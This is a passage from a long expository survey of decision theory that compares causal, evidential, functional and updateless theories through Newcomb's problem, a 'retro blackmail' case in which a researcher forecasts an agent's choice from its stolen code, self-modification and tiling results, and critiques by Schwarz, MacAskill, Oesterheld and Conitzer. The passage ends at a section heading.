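Schwarz's *Binding and pre-emptive binding in Newcomb's Problem* gives a less fanciful version, called Newcomb's Revenge. The boxes look the same, but the predictor puts the million in the opaque box only if she thinks the agent would take *both* boxes in the original problem. Everyone takes both boxes in the Revenge case. If predictions are perfect, agents committed to one-boxing in the original problem get $1,000 in the Revenge case, and those committed to two-boxing get $1,001,000. Committing to one box gains $999,000 in the original problem and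 costs $1,000,000 in the Revenge case, so an agent should commit only if it expects to face the original problem at least slightly more often than the Revenge case.

Schwarz sees no general reason to expect one problem more than the other. A commenter answered that people constantly decide whether to trust one another by judging character, which resembles Newcomb's problem, and that demons who punish the trustworthy are rare. Schwarz doubted that ordinary cases resemble Newcomb's problem so closely, because people care about fairness and reputation as well as their own payoffs.

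Followers of other theories also have to consider their surroundings when they design a successor. In an example from the discussion of *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory*, a player submits a program to join two timeless agents, which can read its code. Omega then picks two of the three to play a Prisoner's Dilemma. Mutual cooperation gives each player 5 and mutual defection gives each 1, while a lone defector gets 6 and a lone cooperator gets 0. If the player submits a causal program, each timeless agent that plays has an even chance of meeting it or the other timeless agent. The timeless agent cooperates, because cooperating gives it 2.5 on average and defecting gives it 1. The causal program defects and gets 6 when it plays, while a timeless program would get 5. So even a player who follows timeless decision theory should submit the causal program. Yudkowsky had claimed that his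 theory would endorse itself only where payoffs depend on the type of decision an agent makes, not on the exact algorithm behind it.

The objection is right about the description. Son-of-CDT is the successor to expect when other parties respond to the agent's choices in the problem at hand and the agent can write whatever conditions it likes. But the objection gives no reason to hope that a causal agent will leave out the exception, because the agent uses its own causal estimates to decide what pays best. If it expects to face ten predictors who have read the original code, the exception looks worth $10,000 to it instead of $1,000. The agent therefore wants the exception more when there are more such predictors, even though the exception will lose it the million.

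Other people can give the agent a reason to leave out the clause that makes an exception for early readers, by reading the new code and objecting to it. Suppose a trading partner inspects the successor at 8:00 and offers a deal worth $5,000 only if the clause is absent. The rewrite affects her decision, so the causal agent counts the lost deal as a cost of including the clause. It will leave the clause out unless it expects to meet more than five early readers.

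### When exceptions are costly or impossible

An exception might also take effort to write, slow the program down, or introduce errors. In Newcomb's problem, even a small drawback would deter the agent, since the exception seems to gain only $1,000 per early reader. In blackmail, the corresponding exception is "pay if the forecast came from the original code". The causal agent estimates that this saves $50(1 − *q*) million each time, where *q* is the probability that the researcher expects a refusal. It will therefore accept large drawbacks to keep the exception, unless it thinks retro blackmail is very unlikely or is nearly certain that the researcher expects a refusal.

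Suppose the agent can't write the clause and has to choose between a successor that refuses every conditional threatener and one that pays them all. Assume the threateners' forecasts are accurate. Refusing saves $100 million for each threatener who reads the new code, because he will leave a refuser alone. It seems to cost $50(1 − *q*) million for each one who relies on the old code. If *q* is zero, the agent chooses to refuse only when it expects more than one threatener who reads the new code for every two who rely on the old. In Newcomb's problem, one for every 979 was enough. An agent that could write the clause but never find out which version a threatener had read would face the same choice.

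The result also depends on whether the agent expects to adopt the general refusal. If it is sure that it will, *q* is one, the apparent loss disappears, and the prospect of a single late reader is enough to justify the change. If it is sure that it won't, *q* is zero, and the change is justified only by the higher proportion of late readers. When the agent expects some late readers but fewer than one for every two early ones, being sure either way leads it to do what it predicted, and CDT alone doesn't determine which prediction it will make.

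A brief obstacle could still have a permanent effect. Once the agent had adopted functional decision theory without the exception, it would treat the forecast made at 6:59 as depending on its choice, and would not add the exception at 7:01 even if it then could. A causal agent that foresaw this would delay the rewrite if it expected to be able to include the exception soon and no late reader was due in the meantime.

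## The view that dependence on the agent's code is what matters

An agent that followed functional decision theory from its first moment would never want the exception for early readers. Soares and Fallenstein, building on earlier work by Yudkowsky and Dai, think this agent is right and the causal agent is wrong. The forecast and the rewrite both depend on what the same procedure decides about the patch, so on this view the agent should choose as if it were setting both.

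### Two lines of thought about the patch

Soares and Fallenstein write out the inner monologues of two agents that consider the patch before any blackmail has happened. Both agents know that the researcher will study an instance of them started from the original code. Their reasoning, in paraphrase and with the losses filled in (in millions of dollars), runs like this:

| | Causal agent | Logical agent |
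|---|---|---|
| How is the instance's choice related to mine? | I don't control it, so I hold it fixed while I compare my options. | It will go through this same reasoning and reach my conclusion. |
| What if I install the patch? | If the instance does too, I lose nothing. If it doesn't, I face the virus, refuse and lose 150. | The instance installs it too, nobody blackmails me, and I lose nothing. |
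| What if I leave it out? | If the instance installs it, I lose nothing. If it doesn't, I pay 100. | The instance leaves it out too, and I pay 100. |
| Decision | Leave it out. | Install it. |

The two agents agree about the researcher's method, the payoffs and what the patch does. They can even agree that the instance will in fact do whatever they do. They disagree about the first row, which is whether an agent that imagines making a different choice should also imagine the instance choosing differently. The rows below it are calculated from that answer.

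Soares defends the logical agent's answer in MIRI's *Decisions are for making bad outcomes inconsistent*, an edited exchange with an anonymous correspondent. The correspondent suspected that problems with perfect predictors are self-contradictory. Soares replied that any deterministic program must imagine impossible things when it deliberates, because it considers several acts but its code allows only one. For him, the issue is "which impossibilities are the right ones to imagine". The causal agent gives weight to the impossible case where it patches itself and a perfect forecaster releases the virus anyway.

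A causal decision theorist can reply that the logical agent also imagines something impossible, since its procedure was always going to reach the conclusion it reaches. Soares would agree. He argues for imagining the logical agent's impossibility rather than the causal agent's because programs built to do so get better outcomes, but two-boxers have long rejected that standard.

### One output in several places

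In *Towards a New Decision Theory*, the 2009 post that introduced updateless decision theory, Dai asks the reader to imagine being a decision algorithm. The algorithm has source code S, receives a string X that contains all its memories and observations, and must return a string Y. Dai then asks what follows if S, given X, returns Y instead of some other string Z. One consequence is that every program that runs S, or a different but logically equivalent piece of code, on X will get Y.

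A researcher who runs the stolen code is in the first group, and one who translates it into another programming language is in the second. Both must also supply the right X, including the news the real agent will have when it decides. It doesn't matter when they stole the code, just as the answer to a sum doesn't depend on when someone works it out.

Yudkowsky and Soares call the relation between two systems that compute the same function *subjunctive dependence*. Between a threatener and an agent, this is code dependence, meaning that the threatener would choose differently if the agent's procedure gave a different output. Yudkowsky and Soares describe an agent that follows functional decision theory as asking what would happen if "this very decision process" reached a different conclusion. The agent recognises that a good predictor has, in effect, a twin of the agent in her mind. A lesion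 that causes cancer contains no such twin, so the same agent smokes in the lesion case.

This treatment of the lesion separates the view from evidential decision theory, which also links the forecast to the choice. Soares discusses a blackmail case that shows the difference. A householder hears a rumour of termites that would cost her $1,000,000. An honest and accurate predictor, who knows whether the rumour is true, sends her a letter asking for $1,000 only if either there are no termites and she will pay, or there are termites and she won't. Once the letter arrives, paying would be good evidence that she has no termites, so an evidential agent pays.

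Soares thinks she should refuse to pay. Her procedure affects whether the letter comes, but not whether she has termites. If the chance of termites is *t*, a policy of paying costs her an extra $1,000 × (1 − *t*) on average and does nothing to prevent them. In retro blackmail, by contrast, the release of the virus depends on her procedure, so a policy of refusing prevents the harm.

### Why choosing a whole policy is not enough

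Updateless decision theory differs from ordinary CDT in two ways, which solve different problems. The agent chooses a whole plan in advance, which is called policy selection. It also uses logical counterfactuals, in which it imagines its procedure giving a different output everywhere at once.

*Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) illustrates the first with a problem called counterfactual mugging. A perfect predictor flips a fair coin. If it lands heads, he asks the agent for $10. If it lands tails, he gives the agent $100, provided that the agent would have paid on heads. An agent that has already seen heads can only lose by paying. But a policy of paying earns $45 on average, so an agent that selects policies pays. For the same reason, it refuses ordinary blackmail after the virus is loose.

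The two changes can come separately, which gives four kinds of agent:

| | Holds fixed what its act does not cause | Sets its procedure's output everywhere |
|---|---|---|
| Picks the best act after each observation | Pays in ordinary and retro blackmail | Pays in both if it meets the virus unpatched |
| Picks a whole policy in advance | Refuses in ordinary blackmail, pays in retro blackmail | Refuses in both |

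The agent at the bottom left is Soares and Fallenstein's causal policy selector. The agent at the top right lacks the other feature. It would install the patch if someone offered it before the virus appeared, because it would see that the forecast varies with its choice. If it never gets the offer, it treats the release as an established fact when the virus arrives and pays, as a causal agent would, and the researcher can foresee this. When Soares and Fallenstein apply updateless decision theory to retro blackmail, they remove the agent's chance to patch itself, and the updateless agent still refuses to pay because it has both features.

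Policy selection doesn't require an agent to ignore everything it learns. The agent can safely treat as settled anything the predictor also treats as settled. Demski and colleagues vary the mugging so that the coin has an unknown bias and the agent sees some practice flips. If the predictor asks what the agent would do after seeing those particular flips, the agent should use them, and pay only if the chance of heads is below 10/11. If the predictor instead averages over all the flips the agent might have seen, the agent should disregard them and pay.

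### How accurate the forecast has to be

With the stakes in retro blackmail, patched agents do better on average if the researcher is right about each kind of agent more than 60% of the time. At exactly 60%, both kinds lose an average of $60 million. In general, the threshold is *h*/(*h* + *d*), where *h* is the damage and *d* is the demand. If the virus would do $500 million of damage and the demand stayed at $100 million, the forecasts would have to be right more than 83% of the time to justify the patch. So a logical agent also has more reason to give in as the threatened damage grows, but only if the forecaster is poor.

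A forecaster who is right 60% of the time depends only slightly on the agent. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) includes a test with an imperfect Newcomb predictor. If the predictor's accuracy is *a*, its forecast amounts to copying the agent's policy with probability 2*a* − 1 and otherwise flipping a coin. At an accuracy of 0.6, the predictor copies the agent only a fifth of the time. With the prizes in that test, one-boxing was the better policy above an accuracy of 0.55, and the learning agents consistently found the better policy. But they had full information about how the rewards depended on their policy, which a real target of blackmail would have to work out for itself.

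The researcher's two kinds of error need not be equally common. The patch is worth having if he releases the virus against patched agents less than two thirds as often as against unpatched ones. Soares and Fallenstein's researcher is very risk-averse, so he might release the virus against only 40% of the agents that would pay in order to keep the rate for those that would refuse down to 1%. Unpatched agents would then lose $40 million on average and patched agents $1.5 million.

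A researcher can have a good overall record even if the forecasts don't depend on the agent's code. If 90% of agents are unpatched, a researcher who always forecasts "unpatched" is right 90% of the time, and installing the patch only adds $50 million to an agent's loss. Even being right about 90% of patched agents and 90% of unpatched agents isn't enough. Suppose two firms make equal numbers of agents, 90% of one firm's agents patch themselves and 10% of the other's do, and the researcher looks only at the maker's name. Patched agents will lose far less on average, but an agent from the second firm will face the virus whatever it decides, so a logical agent from that firm leaves the patch out, just as a causal agent would. The maker's name works like the lesion, unless the researcher's opinion of the firm came from studying this agent's procedure.

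The threshold of 0.6 therefore applies only when the researcher's accuracy comes from reasoning about the agent's procedure. Real forecasts will often mix this reasoning with general knowledge about similar agents. Suppose the researcher has a note that reads "programs of this kind always pay". If this program's procedure had led it to refuse, the note might have been different, or it might have been the same and wrong. Yudkowsky and Soares write that an imperfect model leaves the dependence "weakened, but not eliminated". Their calculator comparison still works when either machine might malfunction, which makes partial dependence plausible, but it provides no way to measure how much the note depends on the program.

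### What would follow if a fixed program did something else

If a program refuses on a given input, supposing that the same code pays on that input contradicts logic, not merely the facts. Soares and Fallenstein call such a supposition a *counterpossible* in *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings*. They know of no formal method for evaluating counterpossibles that is fit for decision theory. Dai's algorithm leaves the evaluation to a "mathematical intuition subroutine", and he treats how it would work as an open problem. Soares concedes that nobody yet knows how to respect these wider dependencies in general, though he thinks many simple cases are clear.

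A causal approach may avoid the difficulty in some cases by intervening on an earlier cause. *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory* (2026) models Newcomb's problem with an arrow from the agent's decision theory to the prediction. If the predictor can observe effects of the theory, such as eye movements or neural activity, her prediction can remain accurate even after an outsider changes the theory. This helps in retro blackmail only if someone changes the theory before the original code is fixed.

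Soares and Fallenstein's first attempt keeps Pearl's graphs but adds a node for the output of the agent's algorithm, A(). The agent sets that node to each policy π in turn and recomputes everything that depends on it, whether causally or logically:

EU(π) = Σ P(*o* | A() := π) × U(*o*)

In retro blackmail, the new node has arrows to the forecast and to the agent's behaviour. Setting it to "refuse" makes the researcher forecast a refusal, so he doesn't release the virus and the agent loses nothing. Setting it to "pay" costs the agent $100 million.

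The calculation is easy once someone has drawn the graph, but there is no general method for drawing it. The agent would have to recognise its own algorithm inside other machines, even when it is disguised or written in another language. Partial matches are harder still. Soares and Fallenstein describe an opponent in a Prisoner's Dilemma who copies the agent 80% of the time and otherwise does the opposite. The opponent's node should depend on both the agent's algorithm and a source of randomness, and searching for exact copies won't reveal that. Even when the nodes are right, nobody has a rule for how a change to one algorithm's output should affect others that merely correlate with it. Soares and Fallenstein list other agents' imperfect models among the unsolved cases, and the researcher's note is such a model.

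Their second attempt does not use the graph. It treats the whole environment as a program, E(), that computes the agent's outcome, and searches for proofs in Peano Arithmetic, a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers. The search starts with the best outcome and tries each policy in turn. It returns the first policy that it can prove leads to that outcome.

Soares and Fallenstein run this search on retro blackmail with the outcomes 0, −100 and −150. The search begins with 0 and tries "pay". An agent that pays gets blackmailed, so there is no proof that paying leads to 0. The search then tries "refuse". The researcher's instance of the agent would also refuse, so he wouldn't release the virus, and this can be proved. The search returns "refuse" without anyone having to specify where the researcher's copy of the agent is in the environment.

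The method would require a machine that can tell whether a proof exists, which no real computer can do in general. Soares and Fallenstein accept this because they want a definition of the best policy, not a practical program. A more serious problem is that the method needs certainty. If the researcher is right only 90% of the time, there may be no proof that either policy leads to any particular outcome, in which case the search falls back on the alphabetically first policy, which here happens to be "pay". So the formal method handles the perfect forecaster but doesn't help with the threshold of 0.6.

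The search can also go wrong without any uncertainty. Suppose a programmer uses it to assess a simple program that always refuses. Peano Arithmetic can prove that the program doesn't pay. In standard logic a false assumption implies anything, so Peano Arithmetic can also prove that if the program pays, it loses nothing. The search tries "pay" first, finds that proof and returns paying as the program's best policy.

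An agent that applies the search to itself avoids this problem. If there were a proof that the agent doesn't pay, the search would find the spurious proof in favour of paying and the agent would pay, contradicting the first proof. So if the axioms are consistent, there is no proof that the agent doesn't pay. The method is still unreliable for judging other agents' choices. Soares and Fallenstein also describe a bargaining game in which two players share up to $10 if their written claims don't exceed that total. A human claims $9, and the updateless agent foresees this and claims only $1. The agent does worse because it can predict the human, and a threatener who acts without forecasting could exploit the same weakness.

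Replacing proofs with probabilities would allow for imperfect forecasts. But the agent would then have to work out how well it does assuming it gives a particular output, which it may know it won't give. If that output has probability zero, the ordinary rules of probability don't define the answer. Evidential decision theory has the same problem.

### Agents that trust their successors

Demski and colleagues take the probabilistic route and ask, more narrowly, when an updateless agent would want to rewrite itself at all. They say an agent *trusts* its successor if it wouldn't prefer to modify that successor when given the chance. A decision theory *tiles* if agents that follow it keep trusting their successors. CDT doesn't tile, because a causal agent that expects to face Newcomb's predictor wants to rewrite itself into a different kind of agent.

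In their model, a policy assigns an action to every observation, and some actions are self-modifications that force particular responses to later observations. Each self-modification has a sham version that looks the same from outside but changes nothing. So for any policy that includes self-modifications, another policy uses the sham versions and then makes the same responses without being forced to. The key assumption, Policy Fairness, is that two policies that behave alike in this way have equal expected utility. An agent choosing its whole policy together therefore never strictly prefers to modify itself.

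In retro blackmail, this makes the patch unnecessary. The researcher cares only whether the agent will pay, so an agent whose policy is to refuse gets the same treatment with or without the patch. This would no longer hold if the researcher could check for the patch but couldn't follow an unpatched agent's reasoning. Even an updateless agent would then have reason to install the patch.

Demski and colleagues leave time and causality out of the formalism to stay close to the spirit of updateless decision theory. The agent evaluates each policy by the utility it expects, supposing that policy is its own, and no rule holds earlier forecasts fixed. The order of events matters only when a particular decision problem specifies it, for instance by ruling out modifications that change an action already taken.

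The theorem therefore can't settle the dispute with causal decision theorists, who reject that way of evaluating policies. It also doesn't guarantee that an updateless agent will refuse. If the agent initially believes that the researcher's forecast is unrelated to its policy, it will expect paying to be better than refusing by $50(1 − *q*) million, where *q* is again the probability that the researcher expects a refusal. The agent will pay and won't want to modify itself. An agent can therefore be stable under self-modification, which CDT agents are not, and still misjudge what depends on its policy.

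Choosing every response in one enormous calculation is also unrealistic, so Demski and colleagues turn to Dai's original version of the theory, which chooses one response at a time. An agent using this version can fail to coordinate its own choices. Suppose an agent must press a green or red button twice, with no memory of the first press, though it knows which press it is making. It gets $10 for green both times, $5 for red both times and otherwise nothing. If it thinks the chance of red on the other press is above two thirds, it presses red.

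Demski and colleagues prove that an agent of this kind also has no strict preference for modifying itself, but they have to assume that such failures don't occur. They also assume that the agent can estimate how good its later choice will be as accurately as if it already knew the choice, which they compare to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know the move. They present all their results as sketches.

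Another difficulty is which beliefs an updateless agent should use to select its policy. If the agent is still working out the logical consequences of what it knows, its earliest beliefs can be almost arbitrary. Acting on the commitments it would have made then could be disastrous, particularly if it had barely begun to consider how a researcher's forecast relates to its own code. Demski and colleagues want such an agent to use its later, better reasoning unless it has a good reason not to, but they don't yet have a formal account of how it would do this.

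Later work has made modest progress. In *understanding trust project update*, from January 2026, Demski describes a follow-up paper, *Communication & Trust*, as an incremental improvement. It drops the special class of self-modifications that always succeed and gives every action some chance of disrupting the agent's computation. *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, a self-published manuscript, tries to replace the chess-move assumption with an error that averages out to zero as the agent learns. Even if the proof holds, an average over many rounds guarantees little about a single act of blackmail. According to *Abram Demski*, a profile on the site of the research mentoring programme MATS, Demski now gives less priority to perfecting decision theory and more to modelling trust between agents that do update on what they observe.

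## The view that a rational agent pays

Functional decision theory has few followers among academic philosophers, and two critics have publicly explained why they reject it. Schwarz's *On Functional Decision Theory* (2018) grew out of his referee report on Yudkowsky and Soares's paper, which a philosophy journal had turned down. The philosopher Will MacAskill followed with *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019). Both think that an agent facing a demand should compare the options it still has, and that refusing is irrational if it leaves the agent worse off than paying would.

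### Paying once the threat has arrived

Schwarz imagines someone with a secret that would ruin them if it came out. A blackmailer will keep quiet in return for a single payment of $1. The blackmailer predicts who will pay extremely reliably, though not infallibly, and the victim is certain never to face a similar situation again, so refusing would deter nobody. A functional agent refuses because agents that refuse rarely get blackmailed. Schwarz calls refusing insane because the blackmail has already happened: "Not being blackmailed isn't on the table." He admits that neither side can prove its judgement from premises the other accepts.

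MacAskill appeals to a principle he calls Guaranteed Payoffs. If an agent is certain what situation it is in and what each option would bring, it should take the option with the highest utility. An agent that finds the virus loose knows that it will lose $100 million if it pays and $150 million if it refuses, so by this principle it should pay.

MacAskill's own example, Bomb, is more extreme. An agent must take one of two open boxes. The left box holds a bomb that will burn the agent to death, and the right box is empty but costs $100 to take. A predictor who errs once in a trillion trillion cases put the bomb there because she expected the agent to take the right box. She would have put no bomb there if she had expected the agent to take the left one. She is long dead and the agent is alone in the universe, so the choice can't influence anyone else. Functional decision theory recommends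 taking the box with the bomb.

Demski defends this recommendation in a comment on the critique. He thinks we should judge a policy by its average result over everything that might have happened under the procedure that put the agent in front of the boxes. An agent disposed to go right always pays $100, while one disposed to go left pays nothing but burns to death in one case in a trillion trillion. Going left has the better average unless burning to death is worse than losing 10²⁶ dollars. MacAskill had seen this standard in Demski's comments on a draft and did not find it compelling. A causal theorist can accept that this calculation shows which disposition is better to have before the prediction is made, and still take the right-hand box after seeing the bomb.

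### Why refusers end up richer

If the researcher forecasts well, refusers do better overall than payers, but only because they face the virus less often. Every agent that does face it would save $50 million by paying.

According to Schwarz, decision theorists have long accepted that it is sometimes better to be irrational, and blackmail is one of his examples. A victim who would ruin both sides rather than pay is not worth blackmailing, so being disposed to refuse protects the victim. That benefit doesn't make it rational to refuse a demand that has already been made.

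Elsewhere, Schwarz describes a dinner for decision theorists. Guests with a record of endorsing CDT choose from a five-star menu, and those who endorse evidential decision theory choose between rotten rat meat and stale bread. The first group eats better, but this isn't evidence for CDT, because the two groups had different choices. Wells's *Equal Opportunity and Newcomb's Problem* likewise distinguishes doing well because of one's opportunities from doing well because of one's decisions. In Gallow's *Riches and Rationality*, a two-boxer concludes that the sign of rationality is how much wealth an agent creates over the long run, rather than how much it has. An agent that pays to stop the virus saves itself $50 million, even though it ends up poorer than an agent nobody threatened.

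The dinner differs from blackmail because the host responds to the theory his guests have endorsed, not to what they would do. Defenders of functional decision theory say it does best in "fair" problems, where the payoff depends only on the agent's behaviour. Schwarz replies that in Newcomb's problem the payoff also depends on what is in the opaque box, which the agent can't control, so a causal theorist could call that problem unfair too. He knows of no independent definition of fairness under which functional agents always do best.

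Comparing average wealth may not consistently favour any theory. Weatherson (2024) argues in *Why ain't evidentialists rich?* that for almost any two theories there are cases where one does better on average, and describes a series of choices in which evidential agents predictably do worse than causal ones.

Schwarz agrees that an engineer designing an agent has good reason to care about such averages, but he points out that the engineer can also build an agent that refuses by changing what it wants. If a causal agent hates giving in so much that paying feels like an extra loss of more than $50 million, it will refuse once the virus is loose, because CDT then recommends refusing. The researcher can see this in the code.

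Pride is a limited defence. An agent that counts giving in as an extra loss of $60 million refuses at the original stakes, but it pays if the virus would cost it $500 million and the demand is still $100 million. A causal agent also would not give itself such pride after the researcher has its original code, because by its present values this just amounts to installing the patch.

### Doubts about what depends on the code

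Schwarz and MacAskill also object to the kind of dependence that functional decision theory relies on. In Schwarz's Procreation case, a man knows that having children would make him miserable. He has reason to believe that his father faced the same choice and followed functional decision theory. If the theory recommended against having children, the man would probably not exist, and he values even a miserable existence. The theory therefore recommends having children, while a causal agent in his place would stay childless and be happier.

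A commenter answered that if the father's choice is guaranteed to match the son's, the story leads to an endless regress of miserable ancestors. Schwarz replied that he meant the match to be only probable. A logical agent can't dismiss the example just because the father's choice is in the past, since it treats the researcher's past forecast as depending on its own choice.

MacAskill considers a predictor who knows only that Scots tend to take one box and the English tend to take both. She isn't running anyone's algorithm, so a functional agent would presumably take both boxes. Demski suggested accepting this. MacAskill thinks the theory would then lose much of its appeal, because the original case for taking one box did not seem to depend on how the predictor worked. He also sees no sharp distinction between a predictor and a statistical regularity. If one gradually became the other, a tiny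 physical change at some point would reverse what the agent ought to do.

MacAskill even doubts that there is always a fact about which algorithm a machine is running. A foreign calculator might print a minus sign exactly when an ordinary one doesn't. The two machines compute the same function if the sign means "positive" in that country, and different functions if it means "negative". MacAskill thinks the choice between these readings is arbitrary, and that the same problem arises when a predictor simulates an agent.

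A causal agent avoids these questions about the researcher, because it only needs to know what its own acts will cause. The rival theory still needs a lot of work to answer the objections, which are most damaging when the forecast is rough. If the researcher runs an exact copy of the agent on the same inputs, it is much clearer in what sense the two share a procedure, whatever one concludes about the calculators.

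### Extending the defence to the patch

Schwarz's blackmail victim already faces a demand. In retro blackmail, the agent considers the patch when the researcher has the agent's code but no virus has been released. The defence of paying therefore has to be extended to cover this earlier choice.

Guaranteed Payoffs doesn't apply directly, because the agent doesn't know the forecast. But suppose the agent had a friend who knew it. The agent would know in advance that this friend would never recommend the patch, and would warn against it if the forecast was "unpatched". It would be strange to install the patch only because no such friend is available.

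On this extension, declining the patch is the same kind of choice as paying, because in both cases the agent takes as given something it cannot change and chooses the best remaining option. A causal theorist who thinks it rational to pay because the virus is already loose should also think it rational to decline the patch, since the agent cannot influence the forecast either.

The extension is less intuitive than Schwarz's example, because before any virus appears, escaping blackmail still seems possible and the agent has not yet received a threat. Someone could agree with Schwarz about paying and still install the patch, like the agent in the earlier table that picks the best act after each observation but sets its procedure's output everywhere. To rule this out, the causal theorist must insist that the agent hold fixed a forecast it has not observed. A logical agent will reply that the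 friend's advice ignores how the forecast varies with the choice, because a friend who reads "patched" is probably advising an agent that will install the patch.

### Good to have, irrational to install

A rational agent might still end up refusing if it had bound itself beforehand. Schwarz, following the philosophers Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne, thinks of binding as turning one's future self into an automaton that carries out a plan without deciding anything. An agent that binds itself before a blackmailer reads its code can therefore be rational throughout, since it made its only decision when the binding could still influence him. In retro blackmail, however, the agent has to decide to bind itself after the blackmailer has obtained its code, and CDT evaluates this decision like any other.

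MacAskill's proposal, Global CDT, evaluates dispositions, rules and characters, as well as acts, by their expected effects. A good disposition can then produce an irrational act. He thinks defecting is the right act in a Prisoner's Dilemma, but the right sort of person may be one who cooperates, if other people can tell what sort of person they are dealing with. He says something similar holds for blackmail.

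By causal standards, the agent would be better off if it had contained the patch from the start, but installing it now is irrational. If the original code had included the refusal, the researcher would have read it there, and the agent would lose nothing instead of $100 million. Installing the patch today doesn't change the original code, which is what the researcher read.

Vaccination is a rough comparison. A vaccine helps if the patient has it before catching the disease, but getting it afterwards may do nothing except cause a sore arm. The two cases differ in that installing the patch shows that the original code was of a kind that leads to the patch, whereas getting vaccinated today is no sign that the patient was protected last year. To a causal theorist, however, this difference is no reason to install the patch.

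### A separate theory of commitment

An online essay, *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as "commitment theory"* (2026), proposes to end the dispute by treating the two sides as studying different subjects. Decision theory would study which choices are rational, and commitment theory would study how people should force their future selves to be irrational. The essay's central idea is a "great commitment", made once and as soon as possible, to do whatever it would have been good to have committed to. Someone who has made this commitment refuses to pay a blackmailer out of loyalty to their past self, but can still agree with Schwarz that paying would be rational.

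The essay claims that this framing leads to the same acts as functional decision theory without any talk of changing the past. In its retelling of Bomb, the agent weeps, admits that taking the left box makes no sense, and takes it anyway. The essay favours the usual framing, but says the new one makes such behaviour easier to understand.

The great commitment is supposed to be "tautologically good", but this is doubtful in retro blackmail. By causal standards, an agent that makes the commitment after the researcher has its code can expect to do worse against him than if it had exempted him from it. It would rather commit to refusing only those who read its code from now on. The essay sets this problem aside for humans in a footnote, because nobody has predicted their earlier selves accurately enough for it to matter. That reason doesn't apply to a program whose original code is in an archive.

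The essay also leaves the choice of counterfactuals to decision theory, and whether an agent pays in retro blackmail depends on that choice. A causal agent still pays even if it always follows the plan with the best causal effects. Separating commitment from choice therefore helps with ordinary blackmail, where both sides of the debate agree on what to commit to beforehand, but not with retro blackmail, where they disagree about the commitment itself.

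### A seller who profits from causal agents

Causal decision theorists can blame two-boxers' lower winnings on what the predictor put in the boxes. In *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists*, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021) look for a case where this defense fails because the agent could have walked away without losing anything.

A seller offers two boxes at $1 each, and the buyer may take one or neither. Yesterday she put $3 in each box that she predicted the buyer would not take. Her predictions are right 75% of the time, and both of them know this. Whichever box the buyer takes, it contains the money only if she was wrong, so her average gain is

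$1 − 0.25 × $3 = $0.25.

A causal agent buys a box willingly. Let *p*₀, *p*₁ and *p*₂ be the agent's probabilities that she predicted no purchase, a purchase of the first box and a purchase of the second box. The first box is full with probability *p*₀ + *p*₂ and the second with probability *p*₀ + *p*₁. These add up to 1 + *p*₀, so at least one box is full with probability 1/2 or more. That box seems worth at least $1.50, for an apparent profit of at least $0.50. Once the agent has paid, it realises that she probably foresaw the purchase and that its box is worth only $0.75.

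The seller only needs to predict which box the buyer will take a little better than chance. If she is right with probability ½ + *e*, she can put any sum between $2 and $2/(1 − 2*e*) in the boxes. The buyer finds a box attractive if the sum is above $2, and the seller makes a profit if it is below the upper limit.

In a second version, the seller predicts the buyer's choice on Sunday and offers the boxes on Tuesday. On Monday, she lets the buyer pay $0.20 to avoid Tuesday's offer. The buyer cannot bind itself to decline on Tuesday. A causal agent foresees that it will buy a box and lose $0.25 on average, so it pays the $0.20. It loses this money for certain, although it could have declined both offers and lost nothing. Oesterheld and Conitzer call the original offer a "devastating counterexample" to orthodox CDT.

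Paying to avoid the patch resembles the buyer's choice, but the buyer can decline both boxes and lose nothing whatever the seller predicted, while the agent in retro blackmail believes that it will lose at least $100 million whatever it does. A causal agent certain that the researcher expects no patch would give up as much as $49 million to stay unpatched, and would end up far poorer than agents that install the patch. A causal theorist can still say that it chooses the best option it has. The agent also doesn't come to regret its choice, because leaving the patch out makes it more confident that the researcher expected this and that the patch would have cost it another $50 million.

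### How causal theorists answer

A causal theorist might give the buyer a coin to toss, so that the seller can't predict which box it will take. Oesterheld and Conitzer answer that the seller could empty both boxes if she sees a toss, which gives a causal agent a reason not to toss. They add that a theory of choice should also work for a deterministic program whose code the seller has.

In *More troublesome sequential choices*, Schwarz denies that CDT, properly understood, recommends buying a box. He thinks a choice must look best given what the agent believes when choosing, and no option in the seller's game does. If the agent leans towards one box, the other looks better, and if it leans towards buying nothing, both boxes look attractive, so it should stay undecided. If the seller can't foresee how the indecision will end, a buyer equally likely to take either box makes $0.50 on average.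 If she can foresee it, there is no stable choice, though Schwarz finds buying nothing intuitively better than buying a box. He accepts paying the $0.20 if the agent knows that it would otherwise foolishly buy one.

Other causal theorists would change how the agent handles risk or uncertainty. Solomon (2025), in *Risk-averse Causalists aren't so easily frustrated*, argues that a risk-averse causal agent can play safe in a case that Oesterheld and Conitzer consider very close to theirs. Oesterheld and Conitzer suggest an agent that uses several probability estimates and judges each option by the worst one. This agent would buy neither box, since either might well be empty, but it would still take both boxes in Newcomb's problem.

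None of these changes would make a causal agent install the patch. The worst loss is $150 million with the patch and $100 million without it, so a cautious agent would not install it. Schwarz's test gives the same result if the forecasts are imperfect. At 90% accuracy, an agent sure that it will install the patch still expects to do $5 million better without it. A causal theorist can therefore change CDT to deal with the seller and keep the same answer to retro blackmail.

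Schwarz discusses a case of Gallow's that is closer to paying to avoid the patch. An agent takes one of three boxes, A, B or C, and can then pay $60 to swap A for B, B for C or C for A. A reliable predictor has put nothing in the box she expects the agent to end up with, $100 in the next box and a debt of $100 in the one before it.

Suppose the agent has taken A. If it swaps, the predictor probably expected it to end up with B, so A holds the $100 debt, which the agent avoids by paying $60. If it keeps A, B probably holds $100, and paying $60 to swap would have gained it $40. CDT favours the swap in both cases. With a perfect predictor, causal agents lose $60, while agents that keep their boxes lose nothing.

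Schwarz thinks this case looks worse for CDT than the seller's. He answers that the setup favours evidential agents, though less obviously than Newcomb's problem does, because the predictor puts a debt in the box a causal agent first takes and nothing in the box an evidential agent takes. A causal agent that spends $49 million to avoid the patch can give the same answer, since the researcher threatens agents like it but not agents that install the patch. Even if this answer shows that the agent isn't irrational, the agent still loses the money. Oesterheld and Conitzer point out that anyone who can profit from causal agents in such situations has an incentive to create those situations.

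## The view that the agent may be inside the threatener's simulation

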